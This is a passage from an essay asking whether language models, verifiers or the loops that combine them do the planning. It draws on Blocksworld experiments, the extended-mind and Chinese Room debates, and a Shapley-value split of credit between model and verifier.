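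These experiments show that a language model can choose an outcome before writing the words that lead to it. However, a rhyme is a single word a short distance ahead, while a plan can have hundreds of steps that depend on each other. None of these studies examined the internal computations of the models that now compete with LAMA.

### Models that reason before they answer

The models compared with LAMA are reasoning models, which write a long working text before answering. In that text they can try a plan, trace its effects, notice a mistake and start again. All of this counts as one proposal in the outer loop, as it did when a model tested its own programs before submitting one. This internal checking does not guarantee success, since GPT-5 still failed on 155 of the 360 problems with ordinary names.

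When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning puzzles, suggested that it searched through possible chains of reasoning, with a learned model rating how promising each one was. This was a guess, because OpenAI hadn't explained how o3 worked. If he was right, the search happened while o3 was working on a problem, but the model guiding it had been trained beforehand.

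Kambhampati gives training a larger role. Developers train reasoning models partly on problems whose answers a program, the verifier, can check, and adjust them so that successful attempts become more likely. In his view, this gradually builds the verifier's signal into the model, which can then write a good plan without a verifier.

Belcamino and colleagues' experiment is a small-scale example of what Kambhampati describes. Their model solved 51.9% of problems in the familiar domains before they began rewarding it according to VAL's verdicts. Halfway through one pass over the training problems, it solved 80.1% without using VAL during the test. But it still failed in the unfamiliar domains, so it had apparently learned from VAL's verdicts what works in particular domains, not a general method of planning.

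There is some evidence that reasoning models also work things out at run time. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote considerably more reasoning when it solved problems with disguised names. A lookup table takes no longer to find an entry with an unfamiliar name, so the extra text suggests that the model was doing more than lookup. It may only have been identifying the familiar domain behind the disguised names.

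A model's own account of its method isn't always reliable, either. When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one. Internally, it had combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. The model gave its explanation after answering, and reasoning that comes before an answer may well influence it more. Even so, a sensible-looking account doesn't prove that the model followed the method it describes.

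### Whether training makes the model less of a planner

A model can still plan using what it learned earlier, as chess masters do when they find their own moves, if it learned a method and not a finished answer. A rule of thumb, such as rebuilding a tower of blocks from the bottom up, is harder to classify. Applying the rule requires attention to the particular blocks, but the insight that makes it work came earlier.

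Training also affects which method a model is likely to learn. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model learning to predict existing text always sees the correct earlier words, even when it would have chosen badly itself, so its poor choices don't affect what follows. In training by reward, the model continues from its own earlier words, so an "a" before "accountant", or a badly placed block, can ruin the result. They suggest that this may put more pressure on models to plan. If so, training on a verifier's signal could also teach a model to look ahead.

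### Tests that could separate the explanations

One useful experiment would be to change a single precondition. Add a fourth block, D, to the three-block problem and leave it on the table. C is still on A, and the goal is still A on B and B on C. The usual six steps still work, including putting C on the table. Now change the rules so that the hand may put down any block except C. The shortest solution replaces one action:

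1. Unstack C from A.
2. Stack C on D.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

A model that returns a stored plan, or that starts by putting every block on the table, will still put C there. A model that only follows the rules for legal moves will avoid that mistake, but it could put C on D, on B or back on A, so if it picks at random it will choose D a third of the time. A model that reasons about what each move makes possible should choose D, because B has to be free to move and A has to be clear.

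The experiment also needs a control, such as a prompt that instead forbids the hand to put D on the table. This changes the prompt by just as much but leaves the original plan valid, so a model that reasons from the rules need not change the plan. Using many such problems, with disguised names and varying numbers of blocks, would make luck and memory less likely explanations.

For reasoning models, researchers could also edit the written reasoning, for example by inserting the false statement that D has another block on top of it. If the model then avoids D, the written reasoning influences the plan. If it still stacks C on D, it may have detected the error, or the plan may not depend on that part of the text. Researchers could also cut the reasoning short, since a model that simply recalls a plan should perform almost as well without the rest.

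None of these tests would show directly that the model chose an early action for the sake of a later one. Researchers would need access to the model's internal state to show that, as in the experiments with rhymes. They could look for activity that represents picking up A, suppress it before the model writes its first action, and see whether the model still unstacks C. If it doesn't, but still writes sensible steps for other goals, that would be good evidence that it had been moving C to reach A.

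## Whether the whole loop plans, and how to divide the credit

The experiments so far have compared the model and the verifier as candidates for the planner, but perhaps neither is the planner by itself. On the *system view*, the loop as a whole plans, even if none of its parts could do so alone.

### The argument for the loop

The view rests on a short argument:

1. Planning takes candidates suited to the goal and a test of those candidates against the goal.
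2. In some loops, the model supplies only the candidates and the verifier supplies only the test.
3. The loop supplies both.
4. So in those loops the loop plans, and neither part does.

The claim that planning needs a test may seem too strict, because Rosie, the repair robot, planned to replace a picture tube without checking that it was broken. A supporter of the system view can reply that the test needn't be a proof and only has to catch a fair share of bad candidates. Rosie, for example, would presumably have rejected a new keyboard as a way to fix the display.

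The argument's description of what each part lacks is more accurate for some loops than for others. VAL never writes an action, so it never has candidate plans of its own. GPT-4 also fits the description, at least in graph coloring, where it rejected nearly all the correct answers it had to check. A reasoning model that traces the effects of its own plan before answering fits much less well.

The argument also assumes that a system plans if it contains everything planning requires. That is plausible only if the parts work together. A hard disk that holds a language model and a copy of VAL does not plan if no program passes plans between them. Defenders of the system view therefore need to explain which connections turn a collection of parts into a planner. Philosophers of mind have argued about a similar question for decades.

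### Tetris and Otto's notebook

The best-known argument that thinking can extend beyond the head comes from Clark and Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* (1998). One of their examples is Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees mentally takes about a second, while turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape would fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would count a process as part of thinking when it happens in the head, we should also count it when it happens outside.

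This principle seems to favor the view that the whole loop plans. Someone solving the three-block problem in her head might imagine picking up A, notice that C is on top of it, and start again. We would count noticing this as part of her planning. VAL does the same job outside the model, so by this principle its check is part of the planning too.

Clark and Chalmers describe a *coupled system* as one in which a person and an outside resource influence each other, and in which removing the resource lowers performance, as removing part of the brain would. GPT-4o scores lower without the loop, which meets the second condition. The first is met only if the verifier's feedback shapes later proposals. If the verifier only filters proposals, this account gives little reason to call it part of the planning.

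Their other example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. He looks up a museum's address in his notebook, as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers say he already believed the museum was at that address before he looked, because he always uses the notebook, can easily consult it and accepts what he finds there. VAL does well by these standards, since the controller consults it about every candidate, gets an answer quickly and never overrules it.

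But Otto is already a thinker before he picks up the notebook. People disagree about whether any part of the loop is a planner on its own, so we can't assume that the loop is a planner with an extension.

Clark and Chalmers also discuss the objection that real thinking is only what a person can do without props, an idea they call the "Naked Mind". They have some sympathy with it and agree that the brain on its own is a proper object of study. Someone who holds the system view can say the same of the language model. They can also accept Kambhampati's claim that language models can't plan on their own, because that claim is about the model without the checker.

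### The man in the room

An older version of the system view comes from the debate over whether computers understand language. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines that he knows no Chinese and is locked in a room with Chinese writing and an English rule book. He follows the rules to choose which symbols to pass out in response to those that come in, and his answers look like a native speaker's to the people outside. Searle concludes that he would understand none of the conversation, and neither would a computer following the same rules.

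According to the "systems reply", the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and scratch paper, and the system understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

We can also imagine one person doing everything the loop does. Suppose a woman memorizes the rules of Blocksworld. She thinks of some actions, works out their effects, finds that one is impossible and tries others until she reaches the goal. She has plainly planned, so Searle's conclusion doesn't carry over.

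She seems to be planning even when she doesn't know what the symbols mean, as the man in the room doesn't with Chinese. In the ordinary version she knows what blocks and towers are. In the disguised version, with actions called "attack" and "feast", she has no idea what the actions are, but she still chooses a sequence because it leads to the required facts. The systems reply is therefore more convincing for planning than for understanding, as long as planning depends on what a system does and not on whether the symbols mean anything to it. Searle would probably reject that condition.

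### Connected to a thinker, or part of one

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa make fun of the extended mind by asking why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answering, on Clark's behalf, that it was coupled to a mathematician. They accuse him of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", inferring that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely. Nerve cells make muscles contract, for example, but aren't parts of the muscles.

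This is a good reply to anyone who says that VAL is part of GPT-4's planning because GPT-4 reads its reports. On the system view, however, VAL and GPT-4 are both parts of the loop by definition, and the open question is whether the loop plans. VAL could be part of something that plans without planning itself, just as a neuron can be part of a brain that adds 2 and 2.

Adams and Aizawa's second objection is harder to answer. They argue that anyone who says a system thinks should be able to say what makes a process thinking, and that close connections between the parts don't settle this. They admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process thinking. *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (Piredda, 2017) counts this missing definition among the main criticisms of the extended mind, and defends the extended mind against it.

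Adams and Aizawa propose "non-derived content" as the condition. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it would, whereas a thought about a stop sign doesn't get its meaning from an agreement. The facts that VAL manipulates are like the stop sign, because "A is on B" means what whoever wrote the domain file intended. By this standard, VAL's checking isn't thinking. The loop could still qualify if the model's internal states have meaning of their own, but whether they do is a separate, long-running dispute.

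The standard also excludes Fast Downward, whose symbols are just as conventional as VAL's. Many people in the dispute over the loop treat classical planners as the clearest examples of planning, and they can't object that the loop lacks non-derived content without giving up those examples. Someone willing to say that classical planners don't really plan could still make the objection.

Adams and Aizawa also argue that tools and brains process information so differently that no science is likely to cover the two together. DVD players, digital cameras and brains all process information, they point out, but only brains are good at recognizing faces in varied conditions. A language model and VAL also differ greatly, but some useful regularities hold for the combination. If proposals are independent and each passes with probability p, the average number needed is 1/p, whatever produces and checks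 them.

### Would a sieve plan?

That regularity may be too general to help the system view, since it also holds for a box of gravel shaken over a sieve, where each stone has some chance of falling through. The box supplies varied candidates and the mesh tests them, but nobody thinks the box and sieve are planning. Searle raises a similar problem for the systems reply. His stomach also processes information under some description, so if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, he sees no way to deny that his stomach understands.

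A supporter of the system view can require that the candidates describe actions nobody has taken yet, and that the test predict what would happen if someone took them. This excludes the sieve, because stones don't describe anything. It also excludes natural selection, which tests actual animals rather than descriptions of them.

The random typist and the verifier still pass, since each page describes six actions and the verifier works out their results. It seems better to count them together as a very bad planner, like the crude search program, than to exclude them because random pages aren't "suited to the goal". If we excluded them, a loop would count as planning only if its chance of success were high enough, and there is no obvious point between one in 34 million and one in 20 at which planning begins.

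### Whose goal the loop pursues

Searle explains that people say an automatic door "knows" when to open because tools are extensions of our own purposes. The same could be true when people say that the loop plans, since only the user wants a tower.

However, having a goal set by someone else doesn't usually prevent planning. A travel agent, for example, plans holidays for her clients. Aristotle's view that people deliberate only about means also allows someone else to choose the end.

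A more awkward problem is that the loop contains the goal twice. The model gets it in English in the prompt, and the verifier gets it as a list of facts in the problem file. Suppose a programmer mistakenly asks the model for a tower with A on B on C, while the file requires C on B on A. The model will propose plans for the tower in the prompt, but the loop will stop only when a plan builds the one in the file. If the backprompts name the unmet conditions, the model may switch to the tower in the file. If they contain only "no", the loop may use up its budget rejecting plans that are correct for the prompt.

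It is hard to say what goal that loop has. An ordinary loop has a single goal only because someone gave both parts the same one, and that person may then count as part of the system. Clark and Chalmers accept that such boundaries can be unclear. They even suggest that some of a regular customer's beliefs about his favorite meals might be held by his waiter.

### A verifier with nothing to reject

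The case for the system view gets weaker as the model gets better. If the model is as good as the imaginary oracle, removing the verifier doesn't hurt performance. Such a model is also unlikely to be merely supplying candidates, and presumably tests its plans internally or uses a method that makes testing unnecessary. Gemini 3.1 Pro performed as well as the oracle on the roughly two thirds of competition problems it solved with a single proposal.

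It would be odd if a model and a verifier formed a planning system on hard problems but not on easy ones. Clark and Chalmers face a similar difficulty with Otto, who relies on his notebook but can't read it in the shower. They reply that the notebook has to be available when he needs it, not at every moment. Similarly, a verifier that would have rejected a bad plan is still part of the system when the model proposes a good one, though it hasn't helped produce that plan.

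Even someone who accepts the system view will want to know how much each part contributes. A company needs to know this, for example, when deciding whether to pay for a better model or better critics.

### Bricks and mortar

The model and the checker may not have separate contributions to measure. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a paper on nature and nurture, Lewontin (1974) argues that when causes interact to produce an event, we can't assign each one a quantity. If two men build a wall and both lay bricks, we can compare their work by counting the bricks each laid. But if one lays the bricks and the other mixes the mortar, comparing the volume of bricks with the volume of mortar would be absurd. Similarly, nobody can say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

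Lewontin distinguishes this from choosing between alternative causes. It can make sense to ask whether a patient's condition comes from one rare gene or from many ordinary genes interacting with the environment, because these are alternative explanations. Genes and environment in general are not alternatives, since every person results from both. He thinks the old argument over nature and nurture arose from treating them as if they were. Asking whether the model or the verifier does the planning can lead to the same mistake.

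Scientists often measure how much of the variation in height across a population goes with differences in genes, instead of trying to divide one man's height. The answer depends on the population. If every team in a planning competition used the verifier VAL, it would account for none of the variation in their scores, even if no team could have managed without it.

Dividing credit into shares makes sense when effects add up. Elliott Sober's 1988 essay *Apportioning causal responsibility* gives an example from physics. We can ask whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, because physicists can calculate the two forces separately, in the same unit, and add them.

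A verifier raises the score by different amounts with different proposers, so the loop doesn't work like this. In trip planning, the loop built by Gundawar and colleagues used the same critics with three models, and added 37 percentage points to GPT-4o's score but only 6 to GPT-4o-mini's and 8 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

### Averaging over the orders of joining

Game theory offers a way to divide the credit anyway. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule, now called the *Shapley value*, for sharing a gain that partners can make only by working together. Each partner's share is the amount by which the total rises when that partner joins, averaged over all the orders in which the partners could join one at a time.

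Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four of these conditions. The shares must add up to the total. Partners who contribute in the same way must get equal shares. A partner who never adds anything must get nothing. If two separate ventures are combined, each partner's share must equal the sum of their shares in the two.

The loop has two parts, so there are only two orders. Let a be the model's score alone and L the score of the loop. Let r be the score when a random proposer takes the model's place but the verifier stays. If a random proposer without a verifier scores zero, then:

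Model's share = ½a + ½(L − r)

Verifier's share = ½r + ½(L − a)

In calendar scheduling, GPT-4o scored 56.1% alone and 83.3% in the loop. Gundawar and colleagues didn't test a random proposer, so suppose for now that r is zero. If the model joins first, it adds 56.1 points and the verifier adds 27.2. If the verifier joins first, it adds nothing and the model adds all 83.3. Averaged over the two orders, the model gets 69.7 points and the verifier gets 13.6. The next table applies the same calculation to trip planning.

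| Task and model | Alone | In the loop | Model's share | Verifier's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar scheduling, GPT-4o | 56.1% | 83.3% | 69.7 | 13.6 |
| Trip planning, GPT-4o | 3.43% | 40.0% | 21.7 | 18.3 |
| Trip planning, GPT-4o-mini | 6.18% | 12.06% | 9.1 | 2.9 |
| Trip planning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.43% | 47.0% | 43.2 | 3.8 |

The "verifier" here includes the repeated attempts and the backprompts, because the single-prompt scores were obtained without them. Its share in trip planning ranges from 2.9 to 18.3 points even though the critics never changed, so the share isn't a property of the verifier alone.

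Rearranging the formulas shows where the shares come from. Let I = L − a − r, which is the part of the score that neither component achieves without the other. Then:

Model's share = a + ½I

Verifier's share = r + ½I

The Shapley value splits this joint gain equally between the model and the verifier. When r is zero, the verifier gets only its half of the joint gain, so it can never receive more than the model. The even split follows from Shapley's conditions, not from what happened in the loop. By the same rule, a man who mixes the mortar for a wall and a man who lays the bricks each get half the credit, even if one worked all day and the other for an hour.

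### How well a blind proposer would do

A proposer that generated random text would presumably solve nothing, but one that generated random itineraries in the right format would solve some of the trip-planning problems. In these problems, the traveler visits each city once and the prompt gives the length of each stay, so the proposer only has to choose the order of the cities.

Three cities have only six possible orders, so ten rounds are enough to try them all. Four cities have 24, so ten different guesses would find a single correct order 42% of the time. Ten cities have 3.6 million, so ten guesses would almost certainly miss it. Gundawar and colleagues used equal numbers of problems of each size from three to ten cities, so a program that guessed orders without repeating itself would solve about 19% of the whole set, or more if some problems have several solutions.

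Each point that the random proposer scores moves half a point from the model to the verifier. With r at 19, GPT-4o's share in trip planning falls from 21.7 points to 12.2, and the verifier's rises from 18.3 to 27.8. The verifier now gets more than twice as much credit as the model, although neither has changed. (A single unchecked guess would also be right about 2.7% of the time. Allowing for that takes about 1.4 points off each share.)

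Calendar scheduling is even easier for a blind proposer. In a one-day problem with 16 half-hourly start times, ten different guesses would include a suitable one at least 62% of the time.

### Scoring reliability instead of solved problems

How we divide the credit also depends on what we score. If we score the share of returned answers that are correct, the loop gets 100%, because Gundawar and colleagues used the benchmarks' own checking code as critics. A random proposer with the verifier also gets 100% if it has enough time to return something. The table compares the two ways of scoring GPT-4o, again assuming that a random proposer solves nothing within the budget.

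| What counts | Calendar: model | Calendar: verifier | Trips: model | Trips: verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 69.7 | 13.6 | 21.7 | 18.3 |
| Reliability of returned answers | 28 | 72 | 2 | 98 |

So the verifier gets about a sixth of the credit for solving calendar problems and nearly three quarters of the credit for reliable answers to them. Both calculations are correct. The first corresponds roughly to the search test and the second to the warrant test.

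Even the reliability score depends on how a proposer that returns no answers is scored. If the random proposer runs out of time, it returns none, so the share of its answers that are correct is zero divided by zero. Treating that share as zero instead of 100% would give the model 78 points in calendar scheduling and the verifier 22.

The split in bits also depends on which part joins first. In the invented 20-step problem, the model got 88% of the 36.5 bits because it joined first. If the verifier joins first and has unlimited time, it turns blind guesses into reliable answers by itself, so it gets all 36.5 bits and the model adds speed but no reliability. Averaging the two orders gives the model 16.1 bits, or 44%.

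### How many parts the loop has

All these calculations assume that the loop has two parts, but it could be divided into more. Gundawar and colleagues tried a version for TravelPlanner in which a program deletes unsuitable accommodation from later prompts. For a five-night trip, for example, it would delete an apartment that requires a seven-night stay. GPT-4o scored 8.3% on a single prompt, 21.1% in the ordinary loop, and 36.1% in the loop with this program added.

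If we count the deletion program as part of the verifier, the model's share of the 36.1 points is 22.2 and the verifier's is 13.9. If we count it as a third part, the model gets 19.7, the verifier 11.4 and the deletion program 5.0. The model has lost 2.5 points only because the 15-point gain from deletion now has three partners instead of two. (Both versions assume that nothing works without the model, and that deletion does nothing without the verifier.)

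### What the shares are good for

The Shapley value is most useful when people have to divide a fixed sum and agree that the Shapley conditions are fair. For example, the team that built the model and the team that wrote the critics could use it to split a prize. A buyer usually needs only the difference in score with and without a component. Adding the loop to GPT-4o raised its calendar scheduling score by 27.2 points, and the buyer can compare that gain directly with the loop's cost.

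Lewontin recommended that geneticists study the *norm of reaction*, a table of how each genotype develops in each environment. The equivalent for the loop would list the score of every proposer with every verifier, including a blind proposer and a verifier that accepts everything. This table would show how swapping any of the listed parts would change the score, and how much each part's share of the credit depends on the choice of comparison.

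But neither the shares nor the table would show whether GPT-4o worked out its itineraries or recalled them, or whether the loop has a goal of its own.
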